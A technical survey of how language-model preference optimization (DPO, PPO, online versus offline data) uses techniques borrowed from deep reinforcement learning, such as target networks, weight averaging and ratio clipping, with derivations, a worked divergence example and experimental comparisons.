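# Target Networks, Moving Averages and Trust-Region Clipping in Preference Optimization of Language Models

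## Preference optimization and the techniques it borrowed from deep reinforcement learning

Preference optimization is a stage in training large language models in which developers adjust a model so that people prefer its responses. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers. An annotator compares two responses to a prompt and marks the better one, and a training algorithm uses many such comparisons to update the model's weights.

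Preference optimization borrowed many of its techniques from deep reinforcement learning, the training of neural networks by trial and reward, which researchers developed largely on video games and simulated robots. That training was often unstable, so researchers developed techniques to stabilize it. Some systems keep a slowly updated copy of a network to compute its learning targets. Some average the weights over many steps. Others limit how much one update can change the policy, the rule for choosing actions, which in preference optimization is the language model itself.

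Language-model researchers have adopted all of these techniques, but their learning problem is different. A game-playing agent gathers its own experience and may act thousands of times before it receives a final score. A language model in preference training often generates no text during the run and learns instead from a fixed set of comparisons between answers to the same prompt. It also starts as a capable pretrained model, whereas a game-playing agent starts from random weights. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued from these differences that most of the principles behind proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, matter less in this setting. The same doubt applies to every borrowed technique, which may have nothing left to stabilize or may help for a reason other than the one its name suggests.

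### From preference pairs to a penalized reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. To turn such pairs into something a computer can optimize, researchers assume that every response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the size of the gap between two scores governs how often people prefer one response to the other. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, gives this assumption a formula:

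$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, people are equally likely to prefer either one. When the rewards differ by 1, people prefer the response with the higher reward 73% of the time, and when they differ by 2, 88% of the time. Since these probabilities depend only on the difference, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

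Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to the pairs by maximizing this probability, then trains the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Left to itself, the second step goes wrong, because the reward model is only a rough guide to what people like. An early application to language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), therefore added a penalty to keep the policy near the original language model. The penalty has stayed in the standard objective ever since:

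$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the supervised fine-tuned starting point. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and a policy without the penalty can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes its penalty as a guard against overoptimization, where true quality falls because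 the policy has been optimized too far against an imperfect reward.

This objective has an exact solution. Dividing it by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization of the expected value of

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)$$

over responses drawn from $\pi$. Now define a normalizing constant for each prompt, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and use it to build a proper probability distribution:

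$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In these terms, the quantity to minimize is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is nonnegative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

The solution is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. If one response's reward is one unit higher than another's, its probability relative to the other increases by a factor of about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$, and by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, when $\beta = 0.1$. A response that the reference model would never produce stays at probability zero whatever its reward. Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. PPO avoids the sum by sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the policy in small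 steps.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, uses the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward, measured in units of $\beta$, gives

$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} = \log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between their rewards. The term cancels. What remains expresses the probability of a human preference through two language models, with no separate reward model. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and maximizing the probability of the observed labels yields the DPO loss. The policy's implicit reward for a response, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$, is $\beta$ times the log-ratio, which is the response's log-probability under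 $\pi_\theta$ minus its log-probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

This is ordinary binary classification, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_r) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_c)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

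(An appendix to the original paper prints the argument of this sigmoid with its sign reversed. The version in the paper's main text is the correct one, and Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, derives it step by step.)

The bracket on the right raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The sigmoid in front scales this update by the probability that the policy's implicit reward assigns to the opposite label.

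Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the default of the original implementation, and the reference model gives the chosen response in a pair a log-probability of −60 and the rejected response −55. At the start of training the policy is identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. Some steps later the policy gives the chosen response −58 and the rejected one −63. The implicit rewards are now $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$ and $0.1 \times (-8) = -0.8$. The margin between them is 1, and the weight has fallen to $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$. At a margin of 3 the weight would be 0.05, and the pair would contribute little to the gradient. If training had pushed the margin to −1 instead, the weight would have risen to 0.73. When Rafailov and colleagues left out the weighting, the model could degenerate.

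A weakness of DPO is that it constrains only the difference between the two log-probabilities. If the policy had moved to −62 and −67 for the same pair, both responses would have become less probable than they were at the start, yet the margin, the loss and the weight would be the same as in the original example. In practice both probabilities often do fall, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, explain why this should be expected. Averaged over responses from the reference model, the implicit reward equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is negative once the policy has moved away from the reference. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses, so the probability of those responses drops. Some of the lost probability goes to responses that no annotator saw. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024),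 in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, connect this drift to overoptimization in methods that have no explicit reward model to exploit. They hypothesize that the loss surface flattens as the sigmoid in the weight approaches zero, making it hard to reverse a run that has begun to lower the chosen probabilities.

DPO still spread quickly. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that many groups were struggling to build open replications of RLHF when DPO appeared in May 2023, and that finding data and settings that made DPO work took until about that autumn.

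### Offline and online data

In preference optimization, the source of the responses and the definition of an action are separate choices. People often merge them by describing DPO as the offline method that treats a response as a single action, and PPO as the online method that works token by token.

Training is offline when the responses come from a fixed dataset and online when the current policy generates them during the run. The loss can be the same in both cases. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used IPO, a relative of DPO that replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error, and varied only the source of the responses. A preference model trained on the same human-labelled pairs judged the online responses, so the online runs used no additional human judgments. In both settings, quality rose and then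 fell on all four datasets as the policy moved away from its starting point. The online runs peaked higher on all four, by a wide margin on summarization and helpfulness and a smaller one on the other two. Tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, since the offline results pooled a sweep over hyperparameters while the online runs used one fixed setting.

It is less clear why online data help. Tang and colleagues tested whether the offline data covered too few kinds of response or contained responses of too low quality, and found neither explanation convincing. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) hypothesizes that the regularization built into these losses does not work properly when all the data come from another policy.

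Training can also fall between offline and online, depending on the age of the sampling model, which generated the responses now in use. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the DPO loss and copied the policy's weights into the sampling model every $s$ steps. Setting $s = 1$ is fully online, and never copying is offline. On AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 model judges the responses and a correction removes the advantage of length, the untrained model had a win rate of 27.3%. Offline DPO reached 53.2%, and fully online training reached 83.1%. Copying every 10 steps reached 81.6%, which was most of the benefit of fully online training. Copying only every 100 steps made training on this task too unstable to use.

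The pattern on mathematics problems was similar, but the differences were smaller. Accuracy on the Math500 test was 53.7% offline, 58.9% when copying every 100 steps and 58.7% online. This comparison is also less clean, because the online and semi-online runs refreshed the reference model as well as the sampling model, while the offline run did not. In the instruction-following runs the reference model stayed fixed, so only the sampling model's age differed.

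In an early comparison on summarization, Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. Lambert, surveying later studies, puts DPO slightly behind the reinforcement learning methods and says one likely cause is its dependence on completions from earlier or other models. That problem is in the data, so it can be fixed without changing the loss.

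### One action or many

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. An analyst may treat either the whole response or each token as an action.

Treating the prompt as the context and the whole response as a single action makes the problem a contextual bandit, a decision problem with one action per context and an immediate reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that bandit problems where the feedback is a comparison between two actions are called dueling bandits. DPO's entire derivation uses the contextual bandit formulation.

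PPO for language models takes a token-level view, in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, the action is the next token, and a response is an episode of many steps. The reward model still scores only complete responses, so treating each token as a step is somewhat artificial. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) assigns the score to the last token and applies a KL penalty, $-\beta\,(\log\pi_\theta - \log\pi_{\text{ref}})$, to every token.

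This multi-step problem lacks most of the usual difficulties of multi-step problems. The next state is always the current text with one token appended, so the transitions are deterministic, as *VinePPO* (2024) states explicitly, and there are no unknown dynamics to learn. Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that the problem reduces to a bandit. Practitioners have long mixed the bandit and multi-step views. The InstructGPT paper calls its environment a bandit, but its method applies the KL penalty at each token and trains with PPO. In their token-level paper, Rafailov and colleagues call it a contradiction to learn the reward as if for a bandit and then optimize per token.

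Ahmadian and colleagues compared two versions of the simplest policy-gradient method, one treating each token as an action and the other treating the whole response as a single action. With GPT-4 as the judge, the whole-response version won 70.7% of comparisons on summarization, against 70.4% for the token version. On a dialogue dataset, it won 37.9% against 36.4% with one base model and 55.3% against 52.3% with another. PPO trailed both versions, at 67.6%, 29.2% and 32.0%. The 32.0% figure may reflect a poorly tuned run, because PPO's dialogue responses averaged 16.5 tokens in one reported comparison. The near-tie between the two simple versions is better evidence than PPO's lower win rates, and it suggests that nothing is lost by treating the response as a single action when the reward arrives only at the end.

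The token-level view can still describe what a model learns from labels that cover only whole responses. When Rafailov and colleagues inserted false details into a summary, a DPO-trained model's per-token implicit reward identified the wrong tokens. Their evidence is qualitative and comes from a few examples.

Standard DPO is offline and treats each response as a single action. Online DPO and the whole-response policy gradient also treat each response as a single action, but they are online. PPO is online and treats each token as an action.

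### Why a labelled pair leaves nothing to bootstrap

The choice of action matters here because of bootstrapping, which means training an estimate toward a target that itself contains the learner's estimate. Suppose a network $V_\theta(s)$ is to predict the total future reward from state $s$. Waiting for the end of the episode is slow and noisy, so value-learning methods commonly regress toward

$$r + \gamma V_\theta(s')$$

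the reward just received plus the network's own prediction for the next state, discounted by $\gamma$. The parameters $\theta$ appear on both sides. An update that corrects the prediction also moves the target.

The DPO loss has no bootstrapped target, because an action that is a whole response has no next state whose value must be predicted. An annotator supplies the label before training begins, so policy updates cannot change it. The gradient weight does depend on the learner, but only as any classifier's error depends on its current predictions. The reference model stays fixed in standard DPO. Lambert notes that developers can therefore compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset before training, which halves peak memory. Bootstrapped targets cannot be precomputed this way for an entire run of value learning.

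One might suspect that the bandit view merely hides the bootstrapping, and that it would come back if each token counted as a step. Rafailov and colleagues carried out that derivation. The optimal value function $V^*$ does enter, through the Bellman equation that links the value of one state to the value of the next. Solved for the reward of a single token $a_t$, that equation reads

$$r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t+1})$$

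In the sum over a response, the value of every state after the first is added once and subtracted once, so the only value left is that of the first state. Both responses start from the same prompt, so this value also cancels when one total is subtracted from the other. This gives the DPO loss again, with no value network.

Even PPO for language models uses little bootstrapping. It trains a value network, but the pseudocode in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) shows that network regressing toward the sum of the observed penalized rewards through the end of the response. PPO bootstraps only when estimating how much better a token was than expected. In that estimate, a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 blends observed rewards with the value network's predictions, and $\lambda = 1$ relies on the observed rewards alone. Ahmadian and colleagues tried four settings from 0 to 1 on dialogue training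 and found that the reward was highest without bootstrapping and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased.

If the policy graded its own responses, DPO's preference labels would depend on the policy being trained. If the reference model were a copy of the policy, refreshed during training, the loss would contain the policy's earlier log-probabilities.

### The borrowed techniques

A target network is a delayed copy of a value network that supplies the learner's regression targets. Deep Q-networks made it a standard part of value learning. It is meant to keep each update from shifting its own target, which can make errors compound. A hard update replaces the copy's weights with the current ones at intervals, while a soft update blends in a small fraction of the current weights at every step.

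**Exponential moving averages.** An exponential moving average (EMA) of weights follows the rule $\bar\theta \leftarrow \alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\bar\theta$, which gives older weights geometrically less influence. Its mean lag, the average age of the weights it contains, is $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ steps, or 99 steps for $\alpha = 0.01$. Training on small random batches makes the weights jitter around a good solution, and averaging cancels some of the jitter. A soft update uses the same rule, but the EMA in its original use does not affect training.

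**Trust regions and ratio clipping.** A policy-gradient estimate is reliable only near the policy that generated the data. The set of policies close enough for it to hold is the trust region. PPO approximates one by tracking the ratio $\rho$ between the probability of a token under the current policy and under the sampling model, and maximizing

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

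where the advantage $A$ is the estimate of how much better the token was than expected. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops producing any gradient once its probability has risen by 20%. As a result PPO can take several updates on one batch of responses before it must generate new ones.

### Four copies of the model

A training run may keep several nearly identical sets of weights, and treating them as interchangeable causes much confusion. Each set is used in a different computation, so each causes different problems when it is too old or too new.

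| Copy | Feeds into | If stale | If too fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | The KL penalty, or the log-ratios in the DPO loss | The penalty holds the policy to a starting point it may have outgrown, and DPO's gradient weight fades | The penalty shrinks toward zero and no longer guards against overoptimization |
| Sampling model | The training responses, and the denominator of PPO's ratio | The responses stop resembling what the policy now writes, and PPO's ratios stray far from 1 | The estimates do not suffer, but every update has to wait for new responses |
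| Target network | The value network's own regression targets | Targets reflect outdated estimates, and learning slows | Each update shifts its own target, and errors can grow |
| Averaged weights for release | Evaluation and deployment, and nothing in training | Early, weaker weights drag the released model back | The jitter of the last few updates remains in the released model |

The reference model and the sampling model are the two most often confused, because PPO uses both in one formula. *VinePPO* puts the sampling model, which is the policy from the previous iteration, in the denominator of the clipped ratio, and subtracts a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the initial fine-tuned model. Ahmadian and colleagues explicitly warn that the old policy in their formula is not the reference model. Because the sampling model changes every iteration, clipping limits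 how fast the policy changes but not how far it can move in total. The KL penalty discourages distance from the initial model, however slowly the policy got there.

The names of these techniques add to the confusion. Gorbatovski and colleagues periodically update DPO's reference model from the policy. They call this a trust region method because it resembles trust-region optimization, but it changes the reference model and is meant to let the policy move further from its starting point without losing quality. The reference model and the sampling model can also be updated together, as Lanchantin and colleagues did in their mathematics runs by copying the policy to both on the same schedule. When they kept the reference model fixed in online training on those problems, response length was more likely to collapse, which shows that the reference model's age mattered separately from the sampling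 model's.

Whether a borrowed technique is useful depends on the training run. A target network is useful only when the target depends on the model being trained, since otherwise the target does not shift as the model learns. Clipping is meant for runs that reuse data after the policy has changed, so a run that generates fresh responses for every update does not need it. Offline DPO reuses its data throughout training, but its loss contains no ratio to the sampling model, so any limit on change there needs a separate justification. A reference model is useful when the reward, or the preference dataset that stands in for it, is imperfect. This is nearly always the case, so a reference model is useful even where the other techniques are not, and letting it follow the policy too closely is risky. Weight averaging helps when updates are noisy enough that an average of many recent weights would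 be a better model than the latest weights alone.

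## Target networks in value learning, from deep Q-networks to language models

Researchers introduced target networks for Q-learning, a method that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. After each observed step, it moves the estimate toward

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

This bootstrapped target assumes the best next action, regardless of which action was taken in the data, so Q-learning can learn from old experience or from another agent's. Q-learning converges when a table stores a separate value for every state and action and the data keep covering all of them, but it can diverge with a neural network. The risk comes from combining bootstrapping, off-policy data (data generated by a different policy) and parameters shared between states, which Sutton and Barto call the "deadly triad" in their textbook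 *Reinforcement Learning*.

### How an update raises its own target

A two-state example, a variant of one that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published in the 1990s, shows how the three interact. State A always leads to state B, and B always ends the episode. Neither step earns any reward, so both true values are zero. The learner has a single parameter $\theta$, and estimates the value of A as $\theta$ and the value of B as $2\theta$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target for A is $0.9 \times 2\theta = 1.8\theta$. An update with step size 0.1 gives

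$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + 0.1\,(1.8\theta - \theta) = 1.08\,\theta$$

Starting from $\theta = 1$, one update raises the estimate for A to 1.08, toward a target of 1.8. The same update raises the target to 1.944, so the gap grows from 0.8 to 0.864. After 100 updates, $\theta$ is about 2,200.

Removing any one part of the triad stops this. Without bootstrapping, the learner would regress toward the observed total of zero, and $\theta$ would shrink by 10% per update. With a separate parameter for each state, an update at A would not change B's value, and A's value would settle at 0.9 times B's. With on-policy data, the step out of B would appear as often as the step out of A, and each update at B multiplies $\theta$ by 0.6, which more than cancels the growth from A.

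A frozen copy of $\theta$ can supply the target instead. While the copy stays at 1, the target stays at 1.8 and $\theta$ converges to it. If the learner refreshes the copy every 10 updates, $\theta$ reaches 66 after 100 updates instead of 2,200. If it refreshes every 50, $\theta$ reaches only 3.2. The estimates still diverge, because each round of 50 updates multiplies $\theta$ by nearly 1.8. Freezing makes each round an ordinary regression, but one parameter cannot fit both states, so successive regressions move $\theta$ in the wrong direction.

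Freezing the target can prevent divergence when the network is flexible enough. Suppose the estimate for B is $2\theta + \phi$, with a second parameter $\phi$, and the data contain nine steps out of A for every step out of B. With a live target, the average update still diverges, and the estimates swing back and forth by about 1% more with each update. With a frozen target and enough updates to fit it, the learner gets B right in the first round and A in the second. More generally, if the network can fit each round's targets exactly, every round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$. A target network therefore protects against feedback within a round, but it relies on the network being able to fit each round's targets.

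Large networks are closer to the flexible case. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, found that deep Q-learning on Atari games often produced value estimates higher than any possible return but rarely diverged without bound. Bootstrapping from a separate network made the inflated estimates less common.

### The deep Q-network ablation

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, trained deep Q-networks to play Atari games from the screen image. A frozen copy computed the targets, and the current weights replaced it every 10,000 updates. The agent also used experience replay, which stores past steps and trains on random samples of them, so that runs of near-identical frames do not dominate an update. Mnih and colleagues switched each technique on and off in five games:

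| Game | Replay and target network | Replay only | Target network only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 316.8 | 240.7 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| Enduro | 1006.3 | 831.4 | 141.9 | 29.1 |
| River Raid | 7446.6 | 4102.8 | 2867.7 | 1453.0 |
| Seaquest | 2894.4 | 822.6 | 1003.0 | 275.8 |
| Space Invaders | 1088.9 | 826.3 | 373.2 | 302.0 |

With replay on, removing the target network lowered the score by between 17% (Enduro) and 72% (Seaquest). Removing replay instead lowered it more in every game except Seaquest. The agents without a target network still learned to play, which fits the later finding that outright divergence is rare. The exact percentages deserve little weight because these runs lasted 10 million frames, a fifth of the length of the main experiments, and the table reports the best evaluation score with no error ranges, but the direction is the same in all five games.

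### Soft updates, and value learning without a copy

Later methods for continuous control, such as moving a simulated robot's joints, mostly replaced the hard update with a soft one. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) blended 0.1% of the current weights into the copy at every step, for a mean lag of 999 steps. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) used 0.5% in *Soft Actor-Critic*, for a mean lag of 199. The deep Q-network's copy had a mean lag of about 5,000 updates. These methods all succeeded with lags that differed by up to 25-fold, which suggests that no particular lag is essential, although the tasks and learning rates also differed.

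Other researchers removed the target network by making the value network less prone to feedback. *DeepMellow* (Kim, Asadi and colleagues, 2019) replaced the maximum in the target with a smoother average over actions, so that one inflated estimate could not set the target alone. *CrossQ* (Bhatt, Palenicek and colleagues, 2024) used batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals using the statistics of the current batch. It passed the current and next states through the same network in one batch, so that both sides of the regression had the same scaling. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) dropped both the target network and the replay memory, and relied on layer normalization and many game environments running in parallel.

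Target networks remain in use where memory allows. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026), on transformers that learn to act from the experience in their input, updates its target network with a hard copy of the trained network's weights every 100 updates. This requires one extra set of parameters and one extra forward pass per batch. The copy steadies the targets, but it does not guarantee that the network will avoid overestimating the value of actions that the data do not support.

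### Language models that bootstrap

The extra memory a target network needs is a bigger problem for language models. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes, on top of the policy and the reference model that training usually already needs. Developers of value-based methods for language models have therefore had a strong reason to avoid using a target network.

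Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) kept the target network in implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), an offline method that treats each token as an action. ILQL trains two estimates, $Q(s,a)$ for a token and $V(s)$ for the text so far. It moves $Q(s,a)$ toward $r + \gamma V(s')$, and fits $V(s)$ to the upper range of the $Q$ values of tokens that occur in the dataset. This approximates the value of the best available token without using values for tokens absent from the data. The $Q$ values used to fit $V$ come from a delayed copy maintained by soft updates. As in the deep Q-network, this copy supplies regression targets to a learner that bootstraps. At generation time, ILQL adds a multiple of $Q - V$ to the scores of an ordinary fine-tuned model, which makes tokens with high estimated value more likely.

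*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (KLQ) has no target network. Its action value is built from the policy's own probabilities:

$$Q_\theta(s,a) = \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} + V_\theta(s)$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty. Fitting $Q_\theta$ to its targets therefore trains the policy as well, with no separate policy loss. KLQ computes the targets once, when it samples a batch of responses, and stores them for four passes over the batch. At the reported settings that means four updates before fresh targets replace the old ones. The stored numbers do the job of a frozen copy, without its memory cost, because an on-policy method discards each batch before the targets get old.

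KLQ still bootstraps substantially, since its targets use $\lambda = 0.95$. The observed total gets 38% of the weight for a token 20 steps before the end of a response, and 8% for a token 50 steps before the end. The rest goes to blends that include the value network's predictions. In an ablation's reward curves, 0.95 was close to the best setting, although higher values sometimes led to faster learning at the start. Ahmadian and colleagues, however, had found that PPO did best with no bootstrapping. The disagreement may come from the different algorithms or from noise, which was considerable in the KLQ runs. With one-billion-parameter models, KLQ reached about the same reward as PPO on summarization and dialogue. A GPT-4o mini judge preferred KLQ's responses at every penalty strength, but on only 32 prompts per task.

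Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, considered a target network and rejected it as inefficient in memory. ShiQ learns offline from single responses with rewards, and treats the model's logits $\ell$, the raw scores from which it computes token probabilities, as action values. Writing $v_\ell(s)$ for the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, the method trains the model to satisfy

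$$\beta\big(\ell(s_t,a_t) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(s_t,a_t)\big) = r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\beta\big(v_\ell(s_{t+1}) - v_{\text{ref}}(s_{t+1})\big)$$

with the last term dropped at the end of a response. Subtracting the reference model's logits gives training a sensible start. If the reward is zero everywhere and the policy equals the reference model, both sides are zero and nothing changes. An earlier version of the loss without this correction would have moved the logits even then.

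ShiQ replaces the target network with a different gradient. Ordinary Q-learning treats the target as a constant and updates only the prediction. ShiQ minimizes the squared difference between the two and lets the gradient flow through both, an approach known as residual learning. In the two-state example, this turns growth of 8% per update into shrinkage of about 6%, because the gradient now accounts for the rising target. The classic objection to residual learning is that when the next state is random, the squared error also penalizes the randomness, which biases the values. This objection doesn't apply to writing a single response, where the next state is never random, but it does apply to conversations, where the next state depends on what the user says.

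One-step targets also spread rewards slowly through text. When the reward arrives only at the end, each update carries it back by one token, so in a simple tabular version a 200-token response needs 200 updates before the reward affects its first token. Clavier and colleagues therefore extend the loss over many steps. They also describe the target network in an earlier logit-based method as unnecessary, but they say they leave it out to save computing resources, which does not show that a delayed copy would not help.

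The choice of whether to bootstrap is separate from how old the bootstrapped estimate should be. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds the average $Q$ value over all possible next tokens to the reward. This prediction of the future carries useful information in that method, since removing it made response length and output diversity collapse on a four-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics. Weights between 0.2 and 1 on the added term worked about equally well, but at a weight of 5 it dominated the reward.

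Two methods for language agents avoid the feedback by computing values outside a network. Network updates therefore cannot shift the values the network learns from, and a target network is unnecessary. *Gated-BEPO* (2026) starts from observed returns and repeats the backup over a graph of the states that agents visited. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, results stabilized after about ten rounds. Averaging over observed next states clearly beat taking the maximum, which can amplify rare transitions. *QLASS* (2025) computes $Q$ values on search trees and then fits a network to them by ordinary regression to avoid the instability of online Q-learning.

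Some methods use the name "target network" for a model copy with a different function. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) likens its averaged reference model to a target network, but that model is used in a KL penalty and supplies no value targets. The same is true of the moving reference models in DPO.

### Targets that a model makes for itself

Preference training has a moving target when the model produces its own labels. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write several responses to each prompt and score them itself. They trained it with DPO on the preference pairs, then repeated the process with the new model. Win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4% over successive models. The labels stay fixed within each round, so the scheme amounts to a hard update with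 a very long interval. Each new model both writes and judges the responses, so these gains cannot be used to separate the effect of the updated judge from that of the updated writer.

Self-distillation tightens the feedback between a model and its training targets, because the same model is both student and teacher. The model writes a response to a prompt, then rereads it as the teacher with extra information in its input, such as a correct solution or an error message. The loss pulls the probabilities that the model assigns without this information (the student's) toward those it assigns with it. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found that a seven-billion-parameter model solved 42% of a set of tool-use tasks unaided and all of them with a demonstration in its input.

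Self-distillation is therefore a form of bootstrapping. The teacher can use the student's current weights, the initial weights or an EMA of the student's weights, and recent experiments have compared all three.

Using the current weights as the teacher usually makes training unstable. In *When Should the Teacher Move?* (Guo, Bi and colleagues, 2026), refreshing the teacher at every step drove sequence lengths past 8,000 tokens by step 10 and forced an early stop. Shenfeld and colleagues saw small random changes in token probabilities grow through the feedback between student and teacher until training diverged. Training also diverged on programming problems in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026). Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) report an exception in *Train Ahead, Distill Back*, where a current-weights teacher did only slightly worse than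 the other teachers on competition mathematics. They trained small adapters instead of the full model, with a low learning rate and tight limits on gradient size, which may have kept the feedback slow enough to be harmless.

| Experiment | Frozen teacher | Averaged teacher | Current weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hübotter and colleagues, programming, best accuracy within 90 steps | 48.8% | 49.3% | 36.1%, then diverged |
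| Guo and colleagues, chemistry, 100 steps | 69.7% | 71.3% | No score, stopped early |
| Guo and colleagues, chemistry, 300 steps | 72.5% | 71.3% | Not run |
| Zhang and colleagues, mathematics | 27.5% | 25.8% | 25.1% |

Frozen and averaged teachers differ much less. In Hübotter and colleagues' experiment with three seeds, the half-point gap in best accuracy was within the error range. Averaged over the whole run, however, accuracy was 45.3% with the EMA teacher and 44.4% with the frozen one, with standard errors of 0.2, so the EMA probably sped up learning a little. The best result in that comparison, 50.6%, came from a teacher that blends the predictions of the initial and current models. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) derives this blend as the distribution closest to the current teacher that stays within a set distance of the initial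 one, and treats the EMA as a substitute that works on weights. The EMA approximates the blend less closely over long runs, because the initial model's share of the average gradually shrinks, while the blend always includes the initial model.

Results from other experiments are mixed. An averaged teacher worked better in Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, in *VISD* (2026) on video reasoning, and in *It Takes Two* (2026) on the appropriate handling of private information. A frozen teacher worked better in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), where an EMA with a rate of 0.05 caused a severe collapse in safety and general ability. A frozen teacher also worked better than an EMA with the same rate on mathematics in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026). There the student learned to write shorter answers and express less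 doubt. Updating the teacher from that student made the teacher more confident in turn, which compounded the effect. The model got worse even with the frozen teacher, so the moving teacher amplified existing damage.

Update rates account for part of the disagreement. After $n$ steps, the initial weights still make up $(1-\alpha)^n$ of an EMA with rate $\alpha$. Hübotter and colleagues used a rate of 0.01 for 90 steps, so the initial weights still made up 40% of their averaged teacher at the end. At a rate of 0.05, they would have made up less than 1%. Several of the favourable results may therefore come from teachers that had moved only part of the way from their initial weights towards those of the model being trained.

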